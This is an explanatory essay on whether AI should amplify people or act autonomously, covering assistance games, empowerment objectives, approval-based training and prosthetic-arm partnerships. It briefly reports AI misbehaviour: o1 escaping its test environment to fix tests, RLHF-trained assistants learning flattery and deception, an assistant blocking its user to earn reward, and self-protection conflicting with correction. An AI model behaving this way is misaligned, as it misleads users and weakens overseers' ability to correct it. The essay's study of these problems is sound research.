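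In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average government's revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, and Saudi Arabia 75%. If corporate taxes' share of revenue in diverse economies rises towards those levels as AI companies grow, Drago and Laine would take it as a rough sign that the curse has begun.

Oil states also supply the best evidence against the argument, because their citizens have fared so differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had resource income slightly above $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014, and one autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. Oman's child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, when Equatorial Guinea's infant mortality was still 109 per thousand. Norway did better still, and its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 per citizen.

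Drago and Laine reply that Norway was a stable democracy with an honest bureaucracy before it found oil, and that this is true of few states. They attribute the generosity of Gulf monarchies such as Oman to fear of revolt, and expect AI surveillance and autonomous drones to remove that fear. They add that AI, unlike oil, won't run out, so its owners won't have the same reason to develop other industries.

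In some research, countries that were already fairly democratic when they found oil avoided the political damage associated with oil wealth, and many of the countries where AI companies will pay most of their tax are democracies. The intelligence curse is therefore most plausible as a prediction about states with weak institutions. For other states, it is a warning that elections and courts would have to make governments serve their citizens, as governments' economic need for those citizens does now.

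The remedy is also temporary. Its proponents do not present augmentation as an "infinitely durable fix", and they concede that AI agents may be the most competitive option in the long run. In April 2025 they used METR's trend to estimate that it would be almost seven years before AI could complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability, assuming that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles about every seven months. At the four-month doubling time reported in late 2026, the same number of doublings would take about four years.

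Drago and Laine hope the delay will allow time for more people to own parts of the AI economy and for politics to catch up. They acknowledge that augmentation may increase inequality by raising the returns to exceptional talent. Drago co-founded the AI company Workshop Labs, according to Future of Life Institute's *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025), so he has a commercial interest in the outcome.

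Thinking Machines repeats the warning about power that does not depend on people and adds a related one about values. It quotes Pope Leo XIV's 2026 encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, which warns that making AI more moral is not enough if only a few people decide what counts as moral. This problem would remain even if everyone kept their job. The lab proposes letting users train their own values into a model's parameters, because prompts change a model's surface behavior but not its deeper habits. It admits that people could also use such thorough control to make a model harmful.

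Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model undermines the argument from knowledge, but they lend some support to this one. They warn that centralised economic power can lead to centralised political power and weaken the incentive to invest in people's skills. If AI can absorb local knowledge, there is less reason to expect people to stay necessary, which makes it more important to worry about what happens when they aren't.

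### Tools that fail as automation and as help

The economist David Autor, who also argues with Acemoglu and Simon Johnson for "pro-worker AI", wrote an essay with James Manyika, a senior Google executive, about what happens when automation falls short. Autor and Manyika (2025), in *A Better Way to Think About AI*, reason like this:

1. An automation tool has to work almost perfectly almost all the time, while a collaboration tool can be useful despite its faults.
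2. When automation fails at a task that matters, a human expert has to step in.
3. A tool designed to do without the expert gives her little help at that moment, and she may be out of practice.
4. Therefore, where full automation is out of reach and expertise still matters, designers should build tools that collaborate.

Autor and Manyika argue that imperfect automation is not a first step towards perfect automation, just as jumping halfway across a canyon is not a first step towards jumping all the way. Nobody would accept a lift that regularly stuck between floors, but a tool that assists an expert can be useful despite its errors. A stethoscope, for example, still helps a doctor even though it misses some heart conditions.

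Their main example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in June 2009. Ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors, and the autopilot disengaged as designed. The pilots had little recent practice at flying by hand, and they received at least 19 warning and caution messages, some inconsistent. The pilots put a sound aircraft into a stall and never recovered.

A head-up display instead projects flight data onto a transparent screen in the pilot's line of sight, and combines direction, pitch, power and airspeed into one symbol. The pilot flies throughout, so if the display fails during landing, the pilot doesn't suddenly have to take over. Airlines have found that planes have fewer tail strikes and burst tyres when pilots land with these displays than when automatic systems do the landing, though airlines may use the two in different conditions.

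Autor and Manyika's medical example is CheXpert, an AI tool that reads chest X-rays. In a study by MIT researchers, it outperformed two-thirds of radiologists, yet giving radiologists its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average. The radiologists often overruled the tool's confident predictions and followed its uncertain ones. Autor and Manyika say that accuracy declined, which is a stronger claim than the one they quote from the researchers. They blame the tool's design because radiologists could not discuss a disagreement with it and had to choose between its answer and their own.

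The argument applies only where full automation is out of reach, as its authors accept. They say that collaboration is not intrinsically better, and that collaborating with a car's transmission would be ridiculous. How much the argument covers therefore depends on how soon AI can fully automate different kinds of work. In August 2025 they wrote that AI probably would not be ready for full automation for "most of the next decade". That forecast was already wrong for mathematics by the end of 2026. It may still hold for whole occupations, because they include tasks with no checkable answer, but METR's estimates suggest that the set of automatable tasks is growing faster than it was when they wrote.

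The canyon is also a doubtful analogy, because a company gets data and revenue from a half-working system while improving it. Autor and Manyika themselves mention that AI assists human drivers, runs taxis without drivers in some cities and may one day take over driving altogether. In driving, imperfect automation does look like a step towards something better.

The crash of Flight 447 can also be read as a reason to build an autopilot that can cope without airspeed data. Gwern notes that human error now causes the overwhelming majority of airline accidents, and doubts that a pilot who supervises an autopilot makes a flight safer overall. Which reading is right depends on how often situations arise that automation can't handle, and on whether a well-practised pilot would handle them better. We can't tell from accident counts alone, because they leave out the flights that pilots saved.

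### Why tools come under pressure to become agents

Gwern makes a more general case against relying on augmentation. His essay responds to a proposal for "tool AI" by Holden Karnofsky, then a charity evaluator. A tool works out which action would best achieve a goal and shows the result to a person, while an agent also carries out the action. Google Maps is a tool because it suggests a route and leaves the driving to the user. Karnofsky thought that very capable AI could remain a tool and be much safer. Gwern argues that agents would be more intelligent than tools and outcompete them economically.

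The economic argument starts from Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster:

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Here h is the share of the original time that the person's part takes, and s is how many times faster the machine's part becomes. Suppose a brief takes 40 hours, of which the lawyer spends 10 reading and deciding, so h is 0.25. If the machine's part becomes ten times faster, the whole job becomes only about 3.1 times faster. Even an infinitely fast machine could not make the job more than 4 times faster. As machines improve, the person's part takes up a larger share of the remaining time, so the gain from removing her grows.

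High-speed trading is an extreme case, because a firm that waits for a person to approve each trade loses to one that doesn't. That speed also makes errors expensive. Gwern mentions Knight Capital, a trading firm whose losses mounted before its staff could find the problem and intervene.

Chess shows how the person's contribution can shrink. In the human-computer team tournaments that Vinge had hoped for, grandmasters at first chose most moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players mainly picked among the computer's suggestions. Gwern reports that from about 2007, human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. People now contribute mostly by preparing openings.

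One response is to make the person's part faster. Thinking Machines blames the slow exchange between people and AI on "a small text box and a long wait", and is building models that can see, listen and accept interruptions while they work. Licklider wanted something similar in 1960. Such models could reduce the time people spend waiting and typing, but not the time they need to think.

Applying Amdahl's law here also means treating the lawyer's ten hours purely as delay. That is right if the client wants only a finished brief. But if the client also wants a lawyer who can answer the judge's questions, she needs some of those hours to understand the case, and cutting them takes away part of what the client is paying for. The economic argument is therefore strongest where only the output matters, as in trading, and weaker where somebody has to understand or defend the result.

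The argument about intelligence is less familiar. An agent can do whatever a tool does by giving its answer and taking no other action, so in principle the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, provided it has enough experience to learn when not to act. An agent can also choose what to learn from. Suppose a system has to find the point on a scale from 0 to 1 where the right answer changes from "no" to "yes", to within a thousandth. With randomly chosen examples, it needs on the order of 1,000. If it can ask about the middle of the remaining range each time, it needs about 10, because each answer halves the range. AlphaGo first learned to predict human Go moves, but it became superhuman only after playing against itself and exploring positions that its human examples did not contain.

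However, choosing what to learn from is a narrow kind of agency. A legal assistant that asks the lawyer about the citation it finds most ambiguous is choosing its own data, but it still leaves every decision about the brief to her. Gwern's second argument therefore counts against fixed tools, such as the legal database, and in favour of assistants that learn from their users. It also supports the view that a good partner needs some initiative, which makes it harder to defend amplification by insisting on passive tools. It does not show that the assistant has to write and file the brief alone.

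Commercial pressure still favours more autonomous AI. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that AI companies build agents because it makes business sense and their users want them. It also says that training AI to be more effective tends to make it act more like an agent, and gives the example of OpenAI's o1 model, which left its test environment to fix broken tests. Drago and Laine propose splitting agency into parts, such as goals, planning and action, and leaving some of these to people. They expect this to be viable for a while, particularly where AI is still weak at long projects. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to remain.

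### What "human in the loop" can hide

If the market favours agents while the public wants human control, companies have a reason to describe agents as if people controlled them. Wilson and colleagues call this "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. They criticise the phrase "human in the loop", which they think reassures people without making clear what the human does.

The phrase "human in the loop" once had a precise meaning. In Sheridan's early work on remotely controlled machines, sensors sent information to a controller, which sent instructions back to the motors, and a person could join that circuit. An AI system that recommends whether to grant a loan has no such circuit, because the decision does not routinely go back to where the information came from. Wilson and colleagues also criticise Shneiderman's reversal of the phrase to "computers in the loop", since it still reduces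 many ways of working together to one.

European law gives companies a further incentive to use the phrase. Wilson and colleagues read the EU's data protection regulation as granting a right to an explanation only for decisions based "solely on automated processing". Adding a person to the process can therefore remove that right, even if the person changes nothing. A proposed directive on AI liability, since withdrawn, also excluded systems in which a human played a role.

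They accept that one kind of system, a machine that improves through its users' feedback, does contain a real loop. But they warn that such loops are not designed for oversight. The lawyer's corrections may improve next month's drafts without stopping an error in today's.

Wilson and colleagues make an argument about language and law. They do not count how often the phrase misleads, but they propose surveys and workplace observation to find out what overseers actually do. Their criticism can reasonably apply to words such as "augmentation" and "human-centred", including when Thinking Machines says that its products extend human will and judgment. They want researchers to ask what the person can see, when she can intervene, and whether her intervention has any effect. A law firm could answer the last question from its own records by counting how often its lawyers changed or refused a brief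 that an agent wrote.

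## Whether the machine partner should have goals, and which ones

An assistant that takes any initiative needs a basis for choosing what to do. If it brings the lawyer a precedent she didn't request, for example, it has to rank that precedent above all the others and above leaving her alone. A research group at the University of Alberta argues that a machine partner should make such choices by pursuing goals. The three main goals researchers have proposed for it are winning the user's approval, serving an aim that only the user fully knows, and increasing what the user can bring about.

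### The artificial arm as an agent

An advanced artificial arm can move in more than 20 independent ways, but its wearer usually controls it with electrical signals from a few remaining muscles. Pilarski, Sutton and colleagues (2017), in *Communicative Capital for Prosthetic Agents*, propose making up for the shortage of signals by giving the arm more autonomy. They hypothesize that designers should treat the arm as an agent, an autonomous, goal-seeking system. They call the wearer the director and the arm the assistant. They define agency as the degree to which a system can have, seek and achieve goals, and they list five attributes that either partner may have.

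| Attribute | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Being a mechanism | Responds to each input in a fixed way | The hand closes in proportion to the strength of a muscle signal |
| Adapting over time | Changes lastingly in response to its situation and its partner's signals | The arm learns which pattern of muscle activity means "turn the wrist" |
| Having a goal | Acts to improve some measure of its own situation | The arm learns the movements that earn the wearer's approval |
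| Modelling the other as adapting | Expects its partner to change, and chooses its signals accordingly | The wearer makes especially clear movements while training the arm |
| Modelling the other as having a goal | Treats its partner as pursuing aims of its own | The wearer gives rewards, knowing that the arm will try to earn more |

With a purely mechanical arm, only the wearer can improve, by getting used to it. Some arms on the market already use software that learns to recognise the wearer's muscle patterns. Wearers who know that the arm is learning also change, by giving it clearer examples. Adding an attribute to one partner can therefore add one to the other.

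A goal gives the machine partner a measure of whether its user welcomed what it did, which adaptation alone does not provide. An arm that only predicts which joint its wearer will use next can become very accurate and still lack this measure. If the arm is designed to maximize reward, the wearer can use reward to correct it in a new situation without specifying the right movement.

Pilarski and colleagues' best example of a useful partner with agency is a guide dog. The dog has to disobey when it notices a danger its owner can't see, and trainers regard a dog that is too obedient as a failure. Owner and dog take turns leading from moment to moment. But this partnership depends heavily on a sighted instructor who understands and trains both of them. Someone who buys an AI assistant that learns usually has no such instructor.

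### Capacity and communicative capital

Pilarski and colleagues then relate agency to capacity, their term for how well the pair performs on a measure such as the time taken to complete a task. Maximum capacity is the best the pair could do, and realised capacity is how well it does now. They add up the attributes of both partners to get the pair's agency, and a curve called the capacity function gives the maximum capacity for each amount of agency. Each measure has its own curve. For example, a wearer might quickly learn new tasks with a prosthetic arm but take much longer to learn to use it without watching it.

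A new pair performs well below its maximum at first because the partners don't yet understand each other. They close the gap by building communicative capital, which consists of the signals, habits and mutual expectations that come from working together. Like other capital, it requires investment. Two colleagues who stop a conversation to define a term lose a minute but save time whenever they use the term again, because it is a short signal for a lot of information they both already have.

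Partners can build such a code without noticing. Pilarski and colleagues describe patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain to treat epilepsy. In one experiment, researchers showed a number only to the right half, which in most people can't produce speech, and asked patients to say it. Patients eventually managed this by nodding. The right half made the head nod that many times, and the left half counted the nods and spoke the number, apparently unaware of what was happening.

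For a person and a machine that both seek goals, Pilarski and colleagues imagine four stages:

1. The director can only signal approval or disapproval, because no other signal has an agreed meaning.
2. The assistant learns to predict approval from the director's face, posture and tone of voice, so the director no longer has to deliver every reward deliberately.
3. The director uses these reactions to teach simple commands, such as pointing, or a cue for changing from one joint to another.
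4. The partners build shorthand out of the commands, so that one brief signal can set off a long sequence of actions.

The lawyer and her assistant might go through something similar. At first she only keeps or deletes passages. Later the assistant notices when she hesitates over a paragraph, then learns what she means by "tighten this", and eventually can produce a draft when she asks for "the usual opening for this judge".

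### Which of these claims are hypotheses

The schema organises ideas about partnership, but it is not a measured relationship between agency and capacity. Agency has no units, and Pilarski and colleagues ask whether it can be measured on a smooth scale and how to find the shape of a capacity function. Their diagrams show capacity rising with agency, but they drew that curve from assumption, not from measurements. They also write that goal-seeking in the assistant "strictly increases the maximum capacity" of the pair, but they assume this rather than derive it.

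Gwern's argument that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool supports a weaker claim, that giving the arm a goal never lowers its maximum capacity. But the argument doesn't cover the capacity achieved in practice, which is what the wearer experiences. An arm that pursues a goal badly can be worse than one that only follows its wearer's commands.

Mathewson, Parker and colleagues are more cautious in their later version of the argument, *Communicative capital* (2022). They accept that a pair can achieve less than the sum of its two members if they interfere with each other. They also cite earlier work in which more agency in the machine placed greater mental demands on its user, who had to act and also keep track of what the machine was learning. People often expect machines to behave as mechanisms, and may lose interest in one that adapts too slowly. The paper calls the four-stage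 progression "hypothetical".

Most of the prosthetic-arm experiments that both papers cite tested machines that adapt, and far fewer tested machines with goals, so the case for adaptation is much better supported. To test the case for goals, Pilarski and colleagues recommend varying each partner's agency separately. Researchers could restrict what the person can see or do, so that the person's skill doesn't hide the machine's contribution. They could also have a hidden human operate the "machine" to find out what a partner far more capable than current technology would add.

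### The last step of the Alberta Plan

Richard Sutton and Patrick Pilarski, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, later made intelligence amplification part of a general programme for AI research. *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski, 2022) sets out twelve steps for the following five to ten years. The first six develop methods that let an agent learn continually to predict and control its input. The next five add planning and combine the parts into complete prototypes. Step 12, "Prototype-IA", is to demonstrate that such an agent can increase the speed and overall decision-making capacity of a second agent "in non-trivial ways". The second agent may be a person or another machine.

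Sutton and colleagues expect two versions of the machine partner. They call the simpler one an exo-cerebellum, after the part of the brain that helps to coordinate movement. It would mainly make predictions and keep constructing new features, the signals it bases those predictions on. The lawyer's exo-cerebellum might warn her that a judge is about to lose patience with an argument. The Frost Hollow experiments, in which one agent's learned predictions trigger signals to another, are a preliminary example. The more ambitious version, an exo-cortex, would also form policies (rules for choosing actions) and plan, and so multiply its partner's intelligence. It might work out which concession the lawyer should make now so that she can win a more important point later.

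The Alberta Plan puts the amplifier last and requires it to be at least as advanced as the agent from Step 10. That agent sets itself subtasks, learns a skill for each one, learns what each skill will lead to, and uses this knowledge to plan. It is already autonomous before it helps anyone. On this view, amplification is one use of autonomous AI, so it is odd to present the two as rival programmes. But Sutton and colleagues also say that research on amplification should run alongside the other steps, and that the last steps are the least concrete and will probably change. A less capable amplifier could therefore come much earlier.

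The description of Step 12 also does not specify what reward the amplifier should receive, even though the plan's agents exist to maximise reward. This omission is important because an exo-cortex with the wrong reward would plan just as well, but towards the wrong goal.

### Approval as the goal

Suppose the lawyer's favourite argument is weak and she hasn't noticed. An assistant that seeks her approval may polish the argument and compliment her on it. One that tries to serve her real aim, winning the appeal, would tell her about the weakness. One that tries to increase her options might outline two other arguments without working out which she would prefer.

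The wearer's approval is the simplest of these goals to implement. Pilarski and colleagues suggest it as an immediate goal for the arm, because the wearer can express it through any channel they already share or through a dedicated button. The arm might also start with goals of its own, such as keeping its motors from overheating, which the wearer could override.

Developers of chatbots use a related method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge a model's responses, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) identify two problems with this method in *AssistanceZero*. People can mistake an unhelpful response for a helpful one, so the training may reward deception or manipulation. The method also usually rewards single responses, which discourages clarifying questions because their benefit comes later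 in the conversation.

An assistant can learn to flatter without any intention to flatter. Suppose the lawyer approves of 9 in 10 compliments and 6 in 10 warnings, with a reward of 1 for approval and −1 for disapproval. The average reward is then 0.8 for a compliment and 0.2 for a warning, so the assistant learns to give compliments. If she loses the appeal, her anger could correct this, but only if she traces the loss to a warning she never received. A guide dog trained purely on approval would have the same problem, because its owner would scold it for stopping at an open manhole if she never found out the manhole was there.

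The second of the four stages may make this problem worse. Once the assistant has learned to read approval in the lawyer's face, it can earn reward by making her look pleased, even if she would not approve on reflection.

### Assistance games

An assistance game removes the reward for flattery by separating what the person wants from what the person says. It is a formal model in which human and machine share one reward, but only the human knows what it is. At each step, both receive

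reward = R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

where s is the current situation, a_H the human's action and a_R the assistant's action. The parameter θ stands for whatever defines the human's aim, which in programming might be a set of tests that the finished code should pass. The assistant can't observe θ. It starts with a probability for each possible value and revises these probabilities as it watches what the human does. Both players try to maximise the expected discounted total of the shared reward.

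Uncertainty about θ gives the assistant a reason to ask. Suppose the lawyer wants either to challenge the court's jurisdiction or to argue the merits of the case, and the assistant gives jurisdiction a 60% probability. A draft on the right subject is worth 10 to both of them, and a draft on the wrong one is worth −10. If the assistant drafts the jurisdiction argument without asking, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If a question takes time worth 1 and she answers truthfully, asking first is worth 10 − 1 = 9, so the assistant asks. Asking is better whenever the assistant is less than 95% sure. At 97%, drafting at once would be worth 9.4, so it would not interrupt her.

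In this model, the assistant gains nothing by fooling the lawyer, because its reward depends on θ and not on how satisfied she seems. Her ordinary actions also become evidence of her aims, so if she opens a file on jurisdiction, the assistant raises the probability of that aim without having to ask her.

Such a game is hard to solve when there are many possible aims. Laidlaw and colleagues report that earlier work had considered fewer than 20. They built a test in the video game Minecraft in which an assistant helps a person build a house from a blueprint that only the person can see. The blueprint is θ, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible blueprints. The pair gains a point for each correct placement or removal of a block and loses a point for each incorrect one.

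A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, PPO, failed at this. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong and reduced its reward, so it learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, which helped slightly. But they warned that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might then gain reward by stopping the human from building so that it could place the blocks itself. A shared reward avoids this incentive.

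Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates guessing the goal from acting on the guess. It extends AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go. One neural network predicts the blueprint and the person's next action, proposes actions for the assistant, and estimates how good the current situation is. A search procedure uses these predictions to simulate possible sequences of actions before the assistant chooses its next action.

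Training requires far more games than people could play, so Laidlaw and colleagues needed a simulated human. They recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions and compared eight models of human play. Models that only maximised reward were unrealistically fast, finishing about 96% of a house in five minutes, compared with 42% for real people. Assistants trained with these models were the worst. The best models combined imitation of the recorded players with planning.

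With one of these simulated humans, the AssistanceZero assistant built 26% of the house and cut the human's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper built 3% and saved about 4 actions. Sixteen real people then built the same house under four conditions in random order, after a practice round. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone, and rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. Participants were impressed by how it used corrections. For example, when it had built the walls too high and the person broke one block, it removed the other extra blocks.

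This is good evidence that an assistant can infer a complicated aim from ordinary behaviour. It is weaker evidence that assistance games are better than approval, because Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare their assistant with one trained by full RLHF, which they thought was hard to apply to Minecraft. Unlike most work, their environment also made the true reward available throughout training, because a program could check every block against the blueprint. For training language models, they suggest that another model could judge from a written description of the task whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant might then learn to please the judge, which would bring back the problem with approval.

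### When aims change or have no fixed form

An assistance game also depends on its model of the human. If that model is wrong, the assistant misreads what people do. It might, for instance, assume the lawyer deleted citations because they were irrelevant when she was only short of space. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object more fundamentally that the approach needs a true reward to exist and be identifiable from behaviour, while people's goals change and often can't be identified. The lawyer, for example, may not know how much risk she is willing to take until she sees a draft that takes too much.

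*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical result on how far learning can go when both partners learn. It studies a game that repeats many times. In each round, the human has a preference, which may differ from the last one, and takes an action. The assistant sees the action, responds, and learns how much reward the two earned together. The human's action both earns reward and gives the assistant information, but the most informative action may not be the one that earns the most reward directly.

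Even a small game of this type, with ten possible preferences and ten possible actions for each player, has 10²⁰ joint strategies. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues nevertheless give efficient algorithms that eventually bring the pair's average reward to at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share in every game, unless two classes of problems that computer scientists believe are different turn out to be the same. The 63% is a worst-case guarantee, so the pair may do much better in particular games.

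Two details of the result bear on communicative capital. In the algorithms, the human changes strategy rarely and the assistant adapts quickly, which suggests that a person can help a learning partner by being consistent. The pair also learns faster if it starts with a shared code linking sequences of human actions to strategies for the assistant. Halving the average shortfall takes roughly 4 times as many rounds with the code and roughly 16 times as many without it. The result thus quantifies the benefit of an agreement made in advance, which Pilarski and colleagues' schema could not do.

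The guarantee assumes that the human follows the prescribed algorithm, which real people won't do. It also assumes that the sequence of preferences is fixed before the game starts, so preferences may change from round to round but not in response to the interaction. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that learning has fundamental limits when preferences do respond to the interaction. The assumption is a serious restriction for a partner that works with someone for years. The lawyer may come to prefer cautious arguments because her assistant drafts them so well, and it is then unclear whether the assistant should serve her old preference or the one it helped to create.

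### Empowerment

An assistant with the third goal doesn't need to know what the person wants. Empowerment, which Klyubin and colleagues defined in 2005, measures how much a person's choices can influence what happens next:

empowerment = max I(A; S′)

A is the person's action, or a sequence of actions, and S′ is the situation that follows. I is their mutual information, the number of bits you learn about the result by knowing the action. The maximum is over all the ways the person might choose. If four choices reliably lead to four different outcomes, empowerment is 2 bits. With eight choices and eight outcomes it is 3 bits, because 2³ = 8. If the result is random whatever the person does, empowerment is zero. Ashby also measured selection in bits, but his amplifier made selections for the person, while an empowering assistant leaves the person with more to select from.

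Working out the maximum is impractical for anything as complicated as writing. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) use a simpler idea to train programming assistants based on language models. A line of code that anyone could have predicted carries little information about how the program will turn out, so the assistant should write such lines and stop when the programmer has a real decision to make.

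Ellis and colleagues build the training examples without needing anyone to rate them. They cut a finished program off at a random point and have a language model estimate how likely each continuation is. They then keep the longest stretch of the original text whose total probability stays above a threshold. Suppose the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.5. The running product falls from 0.99 to 0.94, 0.85 and 0.42, so with a threshold of 0.8 the assistant learns to write three pieces and then stop.

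They first tested the method, which they call Empower, on 554 programming problems, with another language model in the role of the programmer. With one assistant trained this way, the simulated programmer solved more than twice as many problems as with the strongest alternative. A language model had also written the training programs, so no human programmer had been involved up to this point.

Eighteen people then took part in a double-blind study. Each worked on a programming problem alone for 25 minutes, then with each of two assistants for 15 minutes, in random order. One was the Empower assistant, and the other was the same model without the training, limited to short suggestions.

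| | Empower | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per participant | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

Of the 18 participants, 14 preferred Empower, a statistically significant result. A smaller majority, 61%, found its suggestions more relevant, which could easily be chance. The figures also imply that participants accepted fewer suggestions in total from Empower, about 17 each compared with 21. They seem to have liked it because it interrupted less and left them less to undo, as Ellis and colleagues intended. But people can enjoy using an assistant without becoming more capable, and these measures don't establish that anyone wrote better programs. Ellis and colleagues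 also note that they tested only competitive programming problems, which often differ from real code.

It is also debatable how much of this is empowerment. The probability threshold gives only a rough upper bound on how much a piece of text would have empowered its writer, and in effect, the method teaches an assistant to stop when it becomes unsure. Some predictable choices should still be made by a person. Anyone who knows the lawyer might predict that she will advise a client to settle, but she should still make that decision. As models get better at predicting her, more of her work will fall above the threshold. Ellis and colleagues expect later assistants to carry out predictable actions automatically, so an assistant with a goal meant to leave decisions to people could gradually take over more of their work.

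### How empowerment goes wrong

Because empowerment counts outcomes regardless of whether they matter, it can reward useless choice. An assistant that offers the brief in eight typefaces instead of four adds one bit, and so does one that finds eight workable lines of argument instead of four. *Assistance via Empowerment*, or *AvE* (2020), tested an empowerment bonus in a copilot for Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The user study showed the limits of relying on empowerment alone. In one flight, a copilot took over and swung the craft to the left while the player was trying to go right. A goal can't rule this out if it doesn't include where the player wants to go.

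Giving the user more power can also leave other people with less. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving the few good meeting rooms. The manager gains flexibility and the rest of the team loses it, even though harming anyone is not one of the assistant's goals.

Yang and colleagues tested this in simple grid worlds containing a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes to clear or block paths. They trained the assistant to increase the user's empowerment, then compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been under a reference assistant, such as one that acted at random. The bystander lost empowerment in between 27% and 96% of the worlds, depending on the conditions. The researchers designed these worlds to bring out the problem, so the percentages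 don't measure how often it would happen in an office. More capable assistants did not always do more harm, and changing the assistant's objective in the same layouts greatly changed how often the bystander lost empowerment. This suggests that a better goal could prevent much of the damage.

Ellis and colleagues mention a further risk, that an assistant trained to increase its own empowerment would be a general power-seeking agent. They say their method doesn't pose this risk because it concerns the human's empowerment.

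Heitzig and Potham try to repair the measure. They object that the standard version ignores people's goals, assumes that people always find the best action, and leaves out everyone except the user. Their alternative considers a wide range of goals that a person might have, without guessing which one the person does have:

power = log₂ Σ C²

C is the probability that the person would attain a particular goal, discounted for delay, and the sum covers all possible goals. Someone who can attain any of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits of power, as before. Squaring C gives more weight to reliable options. Two certain goals give 1 bit, while four goals with a 50% chance each give 0 bits, because 4 × 0.5² = 1 and log₂ 1 = 0. Options that the lawyer wouldn't know how to use add little, because C depends on how she would actually behave.

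The machine's objective then combines the power of everyone affected, and a shift of power from a stronger person to a weaker one raises the total. Under this rule the scheduling assistant would have a reason to leave some rooms free. Heitzig and Potham argue that such a machine would tend to follow orders, accept correction and avoid irreversible changes. They also expect it to protect itself from harm, since it can't help anyone if it stops working. Self-protection could conflict with accepting correction if the machine overestimated how much it helps.

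So far the proposal rests on proofs and simplified situations, and Heitzig and Potham leave scalable estimates and experiments to a companion paper. The proposal also needs a model of how people would act for each goal they might have. Heitzig and Potham don't have to find out what the lawyer wants, but they still have to predict what she would do. Laidlaw and colleagues' assistants were also most easily misled when predicting what people would do.

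## Learned predictions as signals to a human

A simple amplifier learns to predict one event and warns its user when the event is near, and she decides what to do. It doesn't need to infer anything about her, unlike an assistant that seeks her approval, serves her aims or increases her options. This is the most basic form of the Alberta Plan's exo-cerebellum. Because it has so few parts, researchers have used it to study how a person works with a machine that is still learning.

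Suppose the lawyer argues before a judge who tends to interrupt her after she has spoken for a while. She wears a wristband that should buzz shortly before each interruption, so she can finish her point first.

### Predicting a chosen signal

The wristband's prediction is a general value function (GVF), which has the same form as value but with any chosen signal in place of reward:

v(s) = E[Cₜ₊₁ + γCₜ₊₂ + γ²Cₜ₊₃ + … | Sₜ = s]

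C is the chosen signal, which here is 1 in any step when the judge interrupts and 0 otherwise. Sₜ is the state at the current step t, γ is the discount, and E is the expected value, the average over everything that might follow. The prediction depends on how the lawyer behaves, and here we assume she carries on as she usually does.

Suppose a single interruption, one step long, is certain to come n steps from now. Every other term is zero, so the prediction is γⁿ⁻¹. Suppose also that the wristband buzzes whenever the prediction is above 0.5. With γ at 0.9, the prediction is 0.48 eight steps before the interruption and 0.53 seven steps before, so the buzzing starts seven steps ahead. With γ at 0.8, the prediction is 0.41 at five steps and 0.51 at four, so the buzzing starts four steps ahead. If a step lasts ten seconds, the lawyer gets 70 seconds' notice in the first case and 40 in the second.

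A prediction of this kind combines how soon an event will come with how likely it is. A 60% chance of an interruption in the next step, and no chance of one after that, gives a prediction of 0.6 and the same buzz. The lawyer can't tell from the buzz alone whether an interruption is certain but a minute away, or could come immediately but is only probable.

*The Frost Hollow Experiments* (Pilarski, Butcher and colleagues, 2022) calls this an accumulation prediction and compares it with a countdown. In a countdown, C is 1 at every step, and γ is 1 until the event and 0 when it arrives. The sum is then the expected number of steps left, and the machine warns the user when the prediction falls to a threshold instead of rising above a threshold.

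### The update, line by line

The wristband can learn its prediction during the hearing with an algorithm called TD(λ), a form of temporal-difference learning. The algorithm describes the current state by a list of features, x, and keeps a list of weights, w, with one weight for each feature. The prediction is the weighted sum w·x. If each feature stands for a stretch of time since the last interruption, only one is on at a time, and the prediction is simply that feature's weight. At every step the algorithm makes four updates:

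1. **e ← e + x.** The list e, called the eligibility trace, is a fading record of which features have been on recently. This line adds the current ones.
2. **δ ← C + γ(w·x′) − w·x.** Here x′ is the list of features one step later. The error, δ, is the usual temporal-difference gap between the later estimate, C + γ(w·x′), and the old one.
3. **w ← w + αδe.** Each weight moves to reduce the error, and the weights of recently active features move most. The number α sets the size of the correction.
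4. **e ← γλe.** The record fades. If λ is 0 it disappears at once, and if λ is close to 1 it lasts for many steps.

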